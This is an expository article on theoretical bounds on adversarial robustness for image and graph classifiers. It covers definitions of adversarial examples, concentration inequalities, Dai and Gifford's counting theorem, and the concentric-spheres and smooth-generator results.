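# Theoretical limits on classifier robustness to small input changes, for images and for graphs

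## What a robustness limit is, and what changes when the input is a graph

A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as a photograph or a record of who cites whom, and returns one label from a fixed list. Adversarial robustness is its ability to keep returning correct labels when someone makes small, deliberate changes to the input. Work on image classifiers in 2013 and 2014 showed that they had little of it, and attackers have since broken many proposed defences. These failures raise the mathematical question of how much accuracy can survive small changes at all. A robustness limit is a theorem that puts an upper bound on that accuracy. Most of these theorems grew out of work on images, and it is not obvious which of them remain meaningful when the input is a graph, a set of nodes joined by edges.

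*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) contains the standard image example. GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network, labels a photograph "panda", but labels it "gibbon" after every pixel value shifts up or down by a tiny, fixed amount, in whichever direction increases the network's error. The two pictures look the same to a person. The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reproduces both pictures with their labels.

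Deleting a single edge from a graph can be enough to change a classifier's answer. In *Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data*, Dai, Li and colleagues (2018) attacked a model that sorts scientific papers by topic, using the citation links between them. On Cora, a citation network of 2,708 papers, the model labelled 81.0% of the test papers correctly. For each test paper, they then tried deleting every link within two steps of it, one at a time. Accuracy fell to 70.7%, so for roughly one test paper in ten, deleting one link made the model replace a correct label with a wrong one.

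Both examples involve a perturbation, meaning a change to an input, and a budget, meaning the largest change that still counts as small. Setting a budget requires a way to measure the size of a change. For inputs made of N numbers, the usual choice is a p-norm, which raises the size of each coordinate's change to the power p, adds the results, and takes the p-th root. With p = 2 this gives Euclidean length, and with p = 1 it gives the sum of the sizes of the changes. The survey *It Is All About Data* (Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues, 2023) lists two more measures that share the notation: p = ∞ gives the largest change to any one coordinate, and p = 0 counts the coordinates that changed. If only two pixels change, one by 0.3 and the other by 0.4, the perturbation has size 2 for p = 0, 0.7 for p = 1, 0.5 for p = 2 and 0.4 for p = ∞. The panda picture fits a p = ∞ budget, since every pixel changes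 but none changes much. For strings of bits, the number of positions that differ is called the Hamming distance.

Standard accuracy is the share of inputs that a classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it labels correctly both unchanged and under every perturbation within the budget. Robust accuracy cannot exceed standard accuracy, and it cannot rise as the budget grows. It also depends on which label counts as correct for a perturbed input.

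### Three definitions of an adversarial example

Write h for the classifier, c for the true labelling, x for the original input and x′ for the perturbed one. An adversarial example is an x′ within the budget whose label h(x′) fails to match what it ought to match. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, pointed out that the literature had been using three different standards of comparison:

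- *Prediction change*: h(x′) ≠ h(x). The classifier changes its own answer, and the truth plays no part.
- *Corrupted instance*: h(x′) ≠ c(x). The answer on the perturbed input differs from the true label of the original.
- *Error region*: h(x′) ≠ c(x′). The classifier is wrong about the perturbed input itself. The error region is the set of all inputs on which h and c disagree, and the perturbation has landed inside it.

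A made-up example with two bits shows how they differ. Suppose the true label is the first bit, and the classifier outputs 1 only if both bits are 1. It is wrong on one of the four inputs, 10. The budget is one bit flip.

| Change | Classifier's answer | True label | Prediction change | Corrupted instance | Error region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 → 10 | 1 → 0 | 1 → 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| 11 → 01 | 1 → 0 | 1 → 0 | yes | yes | no |
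| 10 → 11 | 0 → 1 | 1 → 1 | yes | no | no |
| 00 → 10 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 1 | no | no | yes |

The change from 11 to 10 is clearly a failure. In the change from 11 to 01, the true label changes and the classifier correctly changes its answer too, yet this is a failure under two of the definitions. The change from 10 to 11 corrects a mistake but is still a failure under the prediction-change definition. In the change from 00 to 10, the classifier should have changed its answer but did not, which is a failure only under the error-region definition.

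If the classifier is instead perfect, so that h = c, flipping the first bit of any input changes both the classifier's answer and the true label. Under the prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions, every input therefore has an adversarial example, and corrupted-instance robust accuracy is zero. Under the error-region definition, no input has one, because a perfect classifier has no error region. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) make the same point about ideal classifiers in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*. They add that the three definitions nearly coincide for accurate classifiers and changes too small to alter the true label.

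That second condition is plausible for photographs under tiny pixel changes, but for graphs it can fail with one edit. If the task is to count a graph's connected components (the separate pieces it falls into), adding an edge between two pieces changes the right answer. Dai and colleagues tested this task and let the attacker make only edits that left the true count unchanged. On graphs of 15 to 20 nodes, one of their attacks cut a model's accuracy from 98.2% to 39.1%. Because the true count stayed the same, the new mistakes are errors under all three definitions. On real networks, researchers usually can't compute the true label after an edit, which becomes a serious difficulty when the task is to classify single nodes.

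The choice of definition also changes the measured robustness, sometimes by a lot. Diochnos and colleagues trained a simple learner on inputs of 100 random bits, where the true label is 1 only if every bit on a hidden list is 1. With 20 or more bits on the list, inputs labeled 1 are so rare that the 7,232 training examples contained none, and the learner almost always kept its starting rule, which outputs 1 only if all 100 bits are 1. Under the prediction-change or corrupted-instance definition, an attack on this rule needs about 50 bit flips on average. Under the error-region definition, it needs about half as many flips as there are bits on the hidden list, so around 10 for a list of 20.

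Robust accuracy, as defined above, uses the corrupted-instance definition. It is the probability that h(x′) = c(x) for every x′ within the budget. Theorems about adversarial examples often use one of the other two definitions, so interpreting a bound requires knowing which definition it uses.

### Why sets grow quickly in high dimension

Under the error-region definition, an input is vulnerable exactly when its distance from the error region is within the budget. The share of vulnerable inputs, called the adversarial risk, is therefore the probability of the error region expanded to include every point within that distance. This makes robustness a geometric question about how fast a set's probability grows as the set expands.

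The concentration function measures this for sets that already hold at least half the probability. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, define it as

α(b) = 1 − inf { μ(E_b) : μ(E) ≥ 1/2 },

where μ(E) is the probability of a set E, and E_b is E together with all points within distance b of it. In words: among all sets with at least half the probability, find the one that grows least, expand it by b, and α(b) is whatever remains outside. A space is concentrated if α(b) drops quickly towards zero. The classifier appears nowhere in this definition. Only the inputs, their distribution and the distance matter, and that is why the function can yield limits that bind every classifier at once.

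In one dimension, expanding a set slightly can add little probability. If probability is spread evenly along a segment of length 1, the left half expanded by 0.01 covers 0.51 of the segment, so α(0.01) = 0.49.

Take strings of N = 10,000 random bits, and again allow movement of 1% of the full range, which here means 100 flips. Start with the strings that have at most 5,000 ones, which are about half of all strings. Up to 100 flips from this set can reach every string with at most 5,100 ones. The number of ones in a random string averages 5,000 with a standard deviation of 50, so 5,100 is two standard deviations above the mean, and the expanded set holds about 98% of the strings. The number of ones can range from 0 to N, but nearly all strings fall in a central band whose width grows only like √N, so a modest expansion is enough to cross it. No other starting half would grow less. The isoperimetric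 inequality for bit strings (a lower bound on how much a set must grow) implies that Hamming balls, sets of all strings within some distance of a centre, grow least, and the starting set here is such a ball.

The smaller the error region, the more bit flips it takes to reach it from most inputs. Diochnos and colleagues calculate that if a classifier errs on 1% of random N-bit strings, an error is within about 1.17√N flips of 50% of strings and within about 2.34√N flips of 99%. For N = 10,000, that is 117 and 234 flips. A classifier that is right 99% of the time can thus be led to an error from almost any input by flipping just over 2% of the bits. The result holds for any classifier with that error rate and any true labelling, but it requires uniformly random bits, and Diochnos and colleagues state explicitly that such bounds do not cover the distributions that produce images.

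### What a limit can claim

Robustness limits vary in strength. Some, such as the 1.17√N result, show that no classifier can be robust, given certain facts about the inputs and the budget. A limit this broad always needs a condition to exclude trivial cases, because a classifier that gives every input the same label is perfectly robust in the prediction-change sense. Diochnos and colleagues require some initial error, while the counting theorem for images applies only to classes that hold at most half of all possible inputs.

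Other results show that a particular kind of model cannot be robust. One example is a rule that answers 1 only if each of k chosen bits is 1. Diochnos and colleagues show that, on random bits, changing such a rule's answer takes k/2 + 2^(−k) flips on average. With k = 8 that is about four flips, whatever the training procedure and however long the input. A different model can avoid this limit. Changing the result of a majority vote over 10,000 random bits takes about 40 flips, by a simple calculation from the standard deviation above. Limits that come from a model's size or from a shortage of training data can likewise be avoided by changing the model or adding data.

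A certificate, by contrast, is a proof that a given model's answer on a given input cannot change within a stated budget. Xiong and colleagues describe classifiers that output such a certified radius with each prediction. The certificate does not guarantee that the answer is correct. Certificates are compatible with impossibility theorems, but the theorems limit how many inputs can be certified at a given radius. Suppose a classifier with two labels splits the 10,000-bit strings evenly. In each class, the strings more than 100 flips from the other class make up at most α(100), or about 2%, of all strings, so no method could certify a radius of 100 flips on more than about 5% of inputs.

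All three definitions depend only on whether a bad x′ exists, not on whether an attacker could find it in a reasonable time. So a classifier that isn't robust by these definitions may still be hard to attack in practice.

### Graphs as inputs

A graph on n numbered nodes can be written as an adjacency matrix, a square table with a 1 where an edge joins two nodes and a 0 elsewhere. If edges have no direction and no node links to itself, the entries above the diagonal determine the graph. The graph is then a string of N = n(n−1)/2 bits, and the Hamming distance between two graphs on the same numbered nodes is the number of node pairs joined by an edge in one graph but not the other. A theorem about all bit strings therefore applies to graphs, at least formally.

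It is less clear how much this result applies to real graphs. Cora's 2,708 papers form about 3.67 million pairs (N), of which only 5,429, or roughly 0.15%, have a link, so its string of bits is almost all zeros, unlike a random one. A change of √N bits, about 1,900 here, is negligible beside N but equals more than a third of the number of links. The budget for the panda picture, which allows a small change to every pixel, also has no counterpart for links, because a bit can only flip or stay the same.

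The numbering of a graph's nodes is arbitrary, unlike the positions of pixels in an image. Suppose three bits record whether the node pairs 1–2, 1–3 and 2–3 are connected. Three nodes in a row then give the string 110, 101 or 011, depending on which node is in the middle. Any two of these strings are two flips apart, although they describe the same shape. A sensible classifier of whole graphs gives all three the same label. This restricts the classifiers worth considering but doesn't change the distance between graphs on fixed, numbered nodes.

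Many graphs also come with node features, such as the words in each paper in a citation graph. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann, 2018) treats the input as an adjacency matrix plus a table of yes-or-no features, and its budget limits the total number of changed features and changed node pairs.

Whole-graph classification and node classification need separate treatment. In whole-graph classification, each graph is one input with one label, such as a molecule labelled by its function, which closely parallels image classification. In node classification, the nodes typically belong to one large graph and each has its own label. The inputs are interdependent, so one edit can change the predictions for many nodes, and an attacker can mislead the model about one node by tampering with others. Zügner and colleagues therefore distinguish the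 target node from the attacker nodes, whose links and features the adversary controls. They also note that node classifiers often train on the same graph they later label, so tampering with the graph can change the model as well as the input.

The two main kinds of edge budget are a global budget, which caps the total number of changed node pairs, and a per-node budget, which caps the changes at each node. Papers in the Cora citation network have four links on average, so a global budget of four deletions is tiny relative to the network but can remove every link from a typical paper. A cap of one change per node prevents that but permits up to n/2 changes in a graph of n nodes, or 1,354 in Cora. Dai and colleagues cap the total and also allow edits only between nodes within a set number of steps of each other.

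Most of the models under attack are graph neural networks (GNNs). A GNN keeps a list of numbers for each node and updates it in rounds, each time combining the node's own list with those of its neighbours. For a whole-graph label it pools the final lists of all nodes into one. In the graph convolutional network that both research groups attack, one round has the form

H′ = σ( D^(−1/2) (A + I) D^(−1/2) H W ).

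Here H holds one row of numbers per node, initially that node's features. A + I is the adjacency matrix with each node also linked to itself, and D holds the resulting link counts. W is a matrix of learned weights, and σ is a non-linear function, usually one that replaces negative values with zero. The factors of D shrink the contribution of nodes with many links. Deleting an edge therefore changes the weight of every other link at both of its ends, as well as removing one neighbour's direct contribution. After K rounds, a node's output depends only on its surroundings out to about K steps. With the learned weights held fixed, an edit between two nodes that both lie further away cannot affect it.

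## The counting bound for image classifiers

Dai and Gifford (2021), in *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations*, prove by counting that most images in almost any class lie close to an image outside it. They treat a classifier only as a way of dividing all possible images into classes, so the proof needs no assumptions about the data, the training or the model. Dai and Gifford (2023) presented the result at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, under the title *Fundamental Limits on the Robustness of Image Classifiers*.

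### The theorem

An image here is an n-by-n grid of pixels. Each pixel has h channels, typically three (red, green and blue), and each channel takes one of 2^b equally spaced values between 0 and 1, where b is the bit depth. An image therefore has N = n²h channel values, so there are 2^(bN) possible images. A class is the set of all images that the classifier gives the same label.

Dai and Gifford call a class interesting if it is non-empty and contains at most half of all possible images. At most one class can be too large to qualify. They chose the name because picking every channel value at random makes all images equally likely and typically produces static, so a class with more than half of all images must contain many that look like static.

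They count an image as robust if no perturbation within the budget changes the classifier's answer. This is the prediction-change definition. The theorem is that, for every classifier and every c > 0, robust images make up less than

2e^(−2c²)

of any interesting class when the budget, measured in a p-norm, is

(2 + c·√h·n)^(1/max(p,1)).

For p = 0 and p = 1 the exponent is 1, so the budget is about c√N, since √h·n = √N.

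A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels with 8 bits per channel (n = 224, h = 3, b = 8) has 150,528 channel values. With c = 1.5, the budget is about 584 changed values, or 0.39% of them, and the robust share is below 2e^(−4.5), or about 2.2%. So for any classifier, at least 97.7% of the images in any interesting class are within 584 changed values of an image with a different label. Setting c = 1 reduces the budget to 390 values but gives a much weaker bound on the robust share, 27%, while c = 2 increases the budget to 778 values and gives a stronger bound, 0.07%. Below about c = 0.59, the bound exceeds 100%, so the theorem gives no information.

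The budget is a smaller share of a larger image. An image ten times as wide and high has a hundred times as many channel values but only ten times the budget, so the share falls from 0.39% to 0.039%. For a 28-by-28 greyscale image, the same c allows changes to 44 of the 784 values, nearly 6%, which is harder to call small.

### The proof

Make every possible image a vertex, and join two images by an edge if they differ in exactly one channel value. This is called a Hamming graph. The number of steps on the shortest path between two images is then their Hamming distance. (The graph is a device for the proof. The inputs are still images.)

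The proof needs a lower bound on how much a set of vertices grows when all vertices within k steps are added to it. Barber and Erde (2017) note in *Isoperimetry in integer lattices* that finding the slowest-growing sets is NP-hard for graphs in general. Hamming graphs have enough structure to make the problem manageable. For one-bit images, the bound comes from Harper's theorem, which the previous section applied to sets containing half the vertices. *Simple average-case lower bounds for approximate near-neighbor from isoperimetric inequalities* (2016) gives the theorem in a convenient form: if a set is at least as large as a Hamming ball of radius t, then the set together with everything within k flips of it is at least as large as a ball of radius t + k.

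With more than two values per channel, the ordinary ball is no longer always the slowest-growing set. A better candidate for 8-bit images is the set of all images with at most t "bright" channel values, meaning values in the upper 128 of the 256 levels. Changing k channel values in such an image leaves at most t + k bright values. The cutoff for brightness can also be set elsewhere. If a share θ of the levels counts as bright, the number of bright values in a random image follows a binomial distribution with N trials and success probability θ. If F_θ(t) is the probability that this number is at most t, the set contains a share F_θ(t) of all images. Expanding the set to include every image reachable by changing up to k values increases the share to F_θ(t + k).

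Harper showed in 1999 that nothing grows more slowly than the best set of this sort. In the form that Dai and Gifford use, a set S that holds a share s of all images grows, after k changes, to a share of at least

min over θ of F_θ(t + k), where t satisfies F_θ(t) = s.

The minimum over θ is needed because the optimal shape of a set depends on its size. According to Barber and Erde, Harper first solved a continuous version of the problem, and his optimal sets are not nested, so the vertices can't be ordered so that the first k form an optimal set for every k. Such an ordering does exist for one-bit images.

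What remains is a fact about coin tosses. As long as F_θ(t + k) is at most 1/2,

F_θ(t) ≤ 2e^(−2(k−1)²/N) · F_θ(t + k).

The proof starts at the median number of heads, where F_θ is at least 1/2. The median exceeds the mean by at most 1, so a point k below the median is at least k − 1 below the mean. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent quantities, the probability of falling that low is at most e^(−2(k−1)²/N). Dividing by 1/2 gives the factor 2. Dai and Gifford then check that the ratio of the two probabilities only gets smaller farther down the tail, so the bound at the median holds everywhere below it.

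Equivalently, k changes multiply the size of a set by at least ½e^(2(k−1)²/N), provided the enlarged set still holds no more than half of all images. Let C be an interesting class and R its robust images, with k = c√N + 2. By the definition of robust, every image within k changes of R is still in C. If R made up a share 2e^(−2c²) of C or more, enlarging R by k changes would multiply its size by more than ½e^(2c²) and make it larger than C. This is impossible because the enlarged set lies inside C, so R must make up less than 2e^(−2c²) of C. The preprint's appendix has 2 where this growth factor should have ½, but Dai and Gifford's own lemma gives ½, which is exactly enough for the proof. In the worked example the factor is 45, so the class must contain at least 44 non-robust images for every robust one.

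A bound on the number of changed values also gives a bound in other p-norms. A channel value can move by at most 1, so the p-th powers of d changes sum to at most d, and their p-norm is at most d^(1/p). At p = 2, the 584 changes have a Euclidean length of at most about 24. The conversion is crude for large p. As p rises, the budget tends to 1, the full range of a channel, so the theorem is trivial for p = ∞, the measure that fits the panda picture.

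A simple counterexample, not in the paper, shows that no equally general theorem could fill this gap. Suppose a classifier uses only the red value of the top-left pixel and answers "dark" if that value is one of the lowest 128 levels. If every channel value in the image can shift by up to 8 levels, the answer is sure to stay "dark" whenever the red value started among the lowest 120. That covers 94% of the images in the class, whatever the image size.

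### A classifier that comes close to the bound

No proof can bring the budget down from √N to, say, log N. Dai and Gifford show this with a classifier that adds up all N channel values and outputs 0 if the total is below N/2 and 1 otherwise, in effect sorting images into dark and light. The dark class counts as interesting because, by symmetry, it can't be larger than the light one.

A perturbation with 1-norm d moves the total by at most d. A dark image is therefore robust unless its total lies within d of N/2, and few images have totals that close. For the 224-by-224 image, the total has a standard deviation of about 112. Dai and Gifford prove the general statement without the bell-curve approximation. They split each channel value into its leading bit, which is a fair coin toss, and a remainder spread symmetrically around its mean. In N fair tosses, no single number of heads has a probability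 above 1/√N. Each toss shifts the total by a little over a half, so the strip of totals within c√N of the middle covers at most about 2c√N head counts. Adding the symmetric remainders can't increase the share of images in the strip, so that share is at most 2c. Since the dark class holds no more than half of all images, at least 1 − 4c of the class is robust. The exact budget in their theorem is c√h·n − 2, where the 2 allows for rounding. The same budget works for p = 0, because each changed value moves the total by at most 1.

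With c = 1/8, half of the dark class withstands 46 changed values. The upper bound rules out any interesting class in which half the images withstand 325. These numbers differ by a factor of seven, but both grow in proportion to n, so √N is the right rate. A proof that a classifier fails after log N changes therefore has to use some property of that particular classifier.

A calculation that Dai and Gifford do not make can close the gap of seven. It replaces the sum with a majority vote, so that an image is dark if fewer than half of its values are bright. Of all sets that hold half of all images, this dark class grows the slowest as more changes are allowed. The number of bright values has a standard deviation of 194, and half of the dark class lies more than about 131 changes from the boundary. The true limit is therefore 131, up to the bell-curve approximation.

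For one-bit images the sum and the vote coincide, and the dark class is a Hamming ball centred on the all-black image. *Stability for vertex isoperimetry in the cube* (2018) proves that any set of bit strings whose boundary is close to the smallest possible must be close to a Hamming ball or a slight generalisation of one. So if a class of black-and-white images is nearly as hard as possible to leave by flipping a single pixel, it is roughly the set of images that resemble one fixed pattern, which is not useful for recognising objects such as pandas.

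### Bit depth and Euclidean distance

For p of 2 or more, Dai and Gifford's guarantee for the summing classifier is much weaker, since they have to divide the budget by 2^b − 1. The smallest possible change to one channel value is 1/(2^b − 1), and with finer levels an attacker can spread a perturbation more thinly. They asked whether a better example could avoid this loss and proved that none can. For p ≥ 2, less than 2e^(−c²/2) of any interesting class is robust to changes of size

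(c + 2n√h/2^b)^(2/p).

The proof moves from the grid of possible images to the solid cube of all points with N coordinates between 0 and 1. Each image gets a small box of side 2^(−b), and the boxes fill the cube. The procedure starts at a random image in the class and moves to a random point in its box. An isoperimetric inequality for the cube implies that, with probability above 1 − 2e^(−c²/2), some point within Euclidean distance c lies in the box of an image in another class. The procedure moves to that point, then to the image whose box contains it. Each of the two moves between an image and a point in its box covers at most the box's diagonal, n√h/2^b, which gives the second term. The procedure always fails when it starts at a robust image, so the fraction of robust images in the class is at most the failure probability, which is below 2e^(−c²/2).

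The bell curve determines how fast sets grow in the cube, as it does on the Hamming graph. *An isoperimetric inequality for Hamming balls and local expansion in hypercubes* (2018) describes Harper's theorem as a discrete counterpart of the isoperimetric inequality for Gaussian space, where a point's coordinates follow independent bell curves.

Setting c = 3 gives the same robust share as in the earlier example, 2.2%. The diagonals add 2 × 388/256, or about 3, for a total Euclidean length of about 6, compared with 24 from the first theorem. A perturbation of length 6 could change 36 channel values from black to white, or shift every value in the image by about 4 levels out of 255. The theorem guarantees that some perturbation of this length works but doesn't specify its shape.

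| Distance | Budget at which under 2.3% of an interesting class is robust | Average distance between two random images |
|---|---|---|
| Changed values (p = 0) | 584 | 149,940 |
| Sum of changes (p = 1) | 584 | about 50,400 |
| Euclidean length (p = 2) | about 6 | about 159 |

Dai and Gifford prove that the ratio of the two columns shrinks towards zero as images grow, for each fixed p. (The Euclidean average in the table is for 8-bit values; for continuous ones it is about 158.)

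At 16 bits per channel the Euclidean bound falls to 3.01, and with unlimited bit depth it is 3 for an image of any size. This is looser than it needs to be, because Dai and Gifford drop a factor of √(2π) from the inequality for the cube. Keeping that factor would reduce the 3 to about 1.2. The bound can't fall to zero, because the classifier that reads a single red value keeps half of its dark class robust to Euclidean changes of 0.25. The second theorem is weaker than the first at low bit depth, and for a 224-by-224 colour image it becomes the stronger one only at 6 bits or more. Dai and Gifford suspect that a single sharper bound could replace both.

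### Which images the theorem counts

Both theorems give every possible image the same weight. A photograph of a panda counts the same as a frame of static that the network labels "panda", and there are far more images of static than photographs. File compression gives a rough idea of how many more. The raw 224-by-224 image takes 1,204,224 bits. If a lossless format can store every photograph in some collection using 10% fewer bits, the collection contains at most one in 2^120,000 of all possible images, because each photograph needs its own file and there are so few files of that length.

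A network with 1,000 labels must assign one of them to every possible image, including static. Nearly all possible images are static, so any class that contains at least a billionth of them is also static, except for a fraction too small to measure. Even if 97.7% of that class is fragile, every photograph in it could still be robust.

If the classifier has a separate label for static, the theorem applies to a photograph's class, but the photograph itself, which is the image people want to protect, can still be robust. Suppose the class consists of all images that differ from the photograph in at most 584 values. The photograph is then robust to 584 changes. But there are about 65,000 times as many images at exactly 584 changes as at 583, because each further change can fall in any of some 150,000 places and take any of 255 values. Nearly all images in the class are therefore at its outer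 edge, where one more change is enough to leave it, so the class easily satisfies the theorem. A classifier could define such classes for many photographs, provided that the photographs differ from one another in enough values for their classes not to overlap.

This is the most serious restriction on the result, and it results from assuming nothing about the data. A limit that applies to photographs has to weight images by how often they occur, as the bounds that start from a data distribution do.

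### Leaving a class and entering it

Dai and Gifford write in the conference abstract that images "can be moved outside that class". Moving an image into a class can take far more changes. In the extreme case of a class with one member, any change moves that image out, but a random image would need about 149,940 changed values to get in.

For a phone that unlocks when it sees its owner's face, the theorem implies that most of the pictures the phone accepts could be changed slightly so that it rejects them. The theorem does not cover whether a small change could get a stranger's picture accepted, which is usually more important for security.

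Moving an image into a chosen class takes few changes if the class is large enough. Harper's inequality, again using the bell curve, implies that half of all images are within about 600 changes of any class that holds one in 1,000 of all images. If a network divides the images evenly among 1,000 labels, an attacker needs roughly as many changes to get into a chosen class as to get out of one. Diochnos and colleagues' bound for bit strings covers this setting, with an error region that holds a fixed share of the inputs as the target. Dai and Gifford point out that the earlier bound allows robust classes whose share of all images shrinks towards zero. Their own theorem rules out such classes, but it guarantees only that an attacker can change the label, not that the attacker can reach a particular region.

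An attacker also faces a firm limit when the target class is very small. The number of images within k changes of a class is at most the size of the class multiplied by the number of images within k changes of a single image. *The Distance Approach to Approximate Combinatorial Counting* uses this packing argument for bit strings, where the sets that come close to the limit are those with widely scattered members. For 224-by-224 images, fewer than 2^10,182 images lie within 584 changes of any given one. If a class contains less than one in 2^10,200 of all images, nearly all other images are therefore more than 584 changes away from it. The compressible photographs above make up one in 2^120,000 of all images, far below this threshold.

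### Human vision and line drawings

Since the theorem holds for every classifier, Dai and Gifford apply it to people. They imagine a person in a room who views images on a monitor and gives each one a single label or none. The system stores each answer in case the same image returns. This setup meets the theorem's definition of a classifier, and it could be built. If the person leaves at least half of all possible images unlabelled, which is plausible because most look like static, then the labelled images form an interesting class. A small perturbation can therefore turn most of them into images the person would not label. Dai and Gifford conclude that the meaning in most meaningful images depends on tiny fluctuations.

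They connect this with line drawings. A line one pixel wide across an n-by-n image covers about n of its n² pixels, which is the same order as the budget in the theorem. Counted in whole pixels rather than channel values, the budget at c = 1.5 is 338 of 50,176 pixels, enough for a thin line that crosses the image one and a half times. In their demonstration, a sketch of a parachute is visible both over a photograph and over random noise.

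The demonstration shows that changing a few hundred pixels can change what a picture depicts, and a classifier that ignored every change of that size would miss the parachute. Dai and Gifford therefore argue that a vision system aligned with human sight should be sensitive to the small changes that people notice, and they suggest training on such changes explicitly. That advice seems sound, but it rests on the drawing and doesn't depend on the theorem.

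The theorem supports a weaker conclusion than they draw from it. It is about labelled images losing their label, whereas the sketch gives a label to noise that had none. Reversing a perturbation can turn an unlabelled image into a labelled one, but only if the unlabelled image lies next to the labelled class, and a typical frame of static need not. The phrase "most meaningful images" also has the weighting problem described above. If people recognise a parachute sketched on static, then every frame of static with a legible sketch on it is a labelled image, and such frames vastly outnumber photographs. The theorem may be true of human vision only because most of these sketches are barely legible. It doesn't follow that altering 338 pixels could hide a panda from someone looking at a clear photograph, and there is reason to doubt it, since people can recognise pictures through dust and scratches.

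Another difficulty is that the imagined room stores whichever answer a person gives first. Near the limit of legibility, a person might say "parachute" one day and nothing the next, so neighbouring images that look the same can have different labels because the person wavered. Dai and Gifford acknowledge part of this when they note that their results cover hard decisions, and they leave open whether the results extend to the graded judgements that may lie behind those decisions.

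Dai and Gifford also concede that line drawings do not account for the bit-depth theorem. A white line of 338 pixels on a black background has a Euclidean length of about 32, five times the bound of 6. At high bit depth, most labelled images must therefore be vulnerable to some change much smaller than such a line. They mention that human vision is especially sensitive to certain small cues, but they do not describe in general what these changes would look like.

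## Bounds for data spread over a high-dimensional space

The counting bound gives an image of random noise the same weight as a photograph. Five papers from 2018 instead weight inputs by a probability distribution. Each assumes that the inputs are spread over a high-dimensional space, then shows that an input drawn from the distribution is likely to be close to one that the classifier gets wrong or labels differently. The papers differ in the distribution they assume and in how they define an adversarial example. Some of the bounds apply only to classifiers that make mistakes on unperturbed inputs.

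Most of the formulas use the bell curve. Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse function, so Φ(2.33) = 0.99 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) = 2.33.

### Two concentric spheres

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, built a dataset that a simple rule can classify perfectly. Each input is a random point on one of two spheres in N dimensions, and the task is to tell which sphere it is on. Both spheres are centred at the origin, with radii 1 and 1.3. The rule compares the point's distance from the origin with 1.15, and no change with a Euclidean length below 0.15 can alter its answer.

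With N = 500, they trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points, and it made no mistakes on 20 million new ones. They then searched for errors by moving a point in small steps that increased the network's loss, pulling it back onto its own sphere after each step. The true label therefore never changed, so the corrupted-instance and error-region definitions agree here. On the inner sphere, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error they found was 0.18, while the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart. The search found no errors in fewer than 100 dimensions, though this does not prove there were none.

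Their theorem explains how errors can be so rare and yet so close. Suppose a classifier mislabels a share q of the inner sphere, with q at most one half. For large N, the average Euclidean distance from a random point on the sphere to the nearest error is then at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − q) / √N,

whatever the classifier. The proof uses an isoperimetric inequality for the sphere. Among all error sets of a given size, the one farthest from the average point is a cap, the piece of the sphere that a flat cut slices off. Any single coordinate of a random point roughly follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1/√N, so nearly all of the sphere lies within a few multiples of 1/√N of the equator. A cap that holds 1% of the sphere has to start just 2.33/√N from the equator. For N = 500 that is 0.10, and the average distance to the cap is about the same.

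Reducing the error rate increases this distance only slowly. The error rate has to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 600,000 for the distance to roughly double, from 0.10 to 0.21. An error rate of 1 in 10 million would allow an average distance of 0.23, not far above the 0.18 that Gilmer and colleagues measured. They also trained 60 networks of three designs on training sets of five sizes. Wherever they could measure the error rate, the distance to the nearest error was close to the theoretical maximum. An eight-layer network with 29 million parameters did about as well as a much simpler one.

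The simpler model shows where such rare errors come from. It rotates a point's coordinates, squares them, and labels the point by whether their weighted sum exceeds 1. It makes no errors exactly when all 500 weights lie between 1/1.3² (about 0.59) and 1. After training on a million points, either 325 or 394 of the weights were outside this range (the paper gives both counts), yet the estimated error rate was 10⁻¹¹ or lower. In a random point every coordinate has a similar size, so the effects of weights that are too high and too low cancel out. An attacker can break this cancellation by rotating the point towards the coordinates whose weights are too high.

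With unlimited fresh training points, the same model learned weights all within the range, and its adversarial examples disappeared. The theorem therefore shows only that a classifier with a given error rate can't keep its errors far from typical data points, and it doesn't rule out solving the task robustly. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) argues that a different method can learn a nearly perfect and robust classifier for the spheres from a modest sample. Giving each point the label of its nearest training example does not work. Two random points on the outer sphere are typically 1.84 apart, but a point on the outer sphere is only about 1.64 from a random point on the inner one, so its nearest neighbour usually has the wrong label.

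### Images from a smooth generator

Photographs aren't spread over a sphere, but a neural network can turn random numbers into images that look like photographs. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, assume that the data come from such a generator, g. It takes a latent vector z, which is a list of d independent numbers drawn from a bell curve, and outputs an image g(z). They use the prediction-change definition and allow any norm as the distance between images.

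Their assumption is that g is smooth, so a small step in z produces only a small change in the image. In the simplest case g has a Lipschitz constant L, meaning that a step of length t changes the image by at most Lt. If a classifier gives none of its labels to more than half of the generated images, the share of them whose label some perturbation of size η or less can change is at least

1 − √(π/2) · exp(−η²/(2L²)).

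At η = 2L this is 83%. The proof works in the latent space, where each label corresponds to a region. The isoperimetric inequality for the bell curve implies that, of all regions with a given probability, a half-space (everything on one side of a flat cut) gains the least probability when expanded by a given distance. Expanding the other labels' regions by η/L therefore covers most of the region for any one label. By smoothness, a latent step of that length changes the image by at most η.

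Whether 2L is small depends on d, because the latent vector is typically about √d long. If L = 1 and the images are scaled to have the same typical length, a perturbation of size 2 is 20% of an image's length for d = 100 and 2% for d = 10,000. The number of labels matters less. With equally common labels and d = 100, the bound on the median perturbation falls from 6.7% of an image's length for two labels to 3.6% for ten and 2.0% for a thousand.

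*Adversarial robustness for latent models* (2021) uses handwritten zeros and sixes to illustrate how latent dimension affects robustness. It fits models with 1, 10 and 100 latent dimensions, then attacks the Bayes classifier, which picks whichever digit is more likely under the fitted model. In the examples shown, the attack needed changes of Euclidean length 22.6, 11 and 7 respectively.

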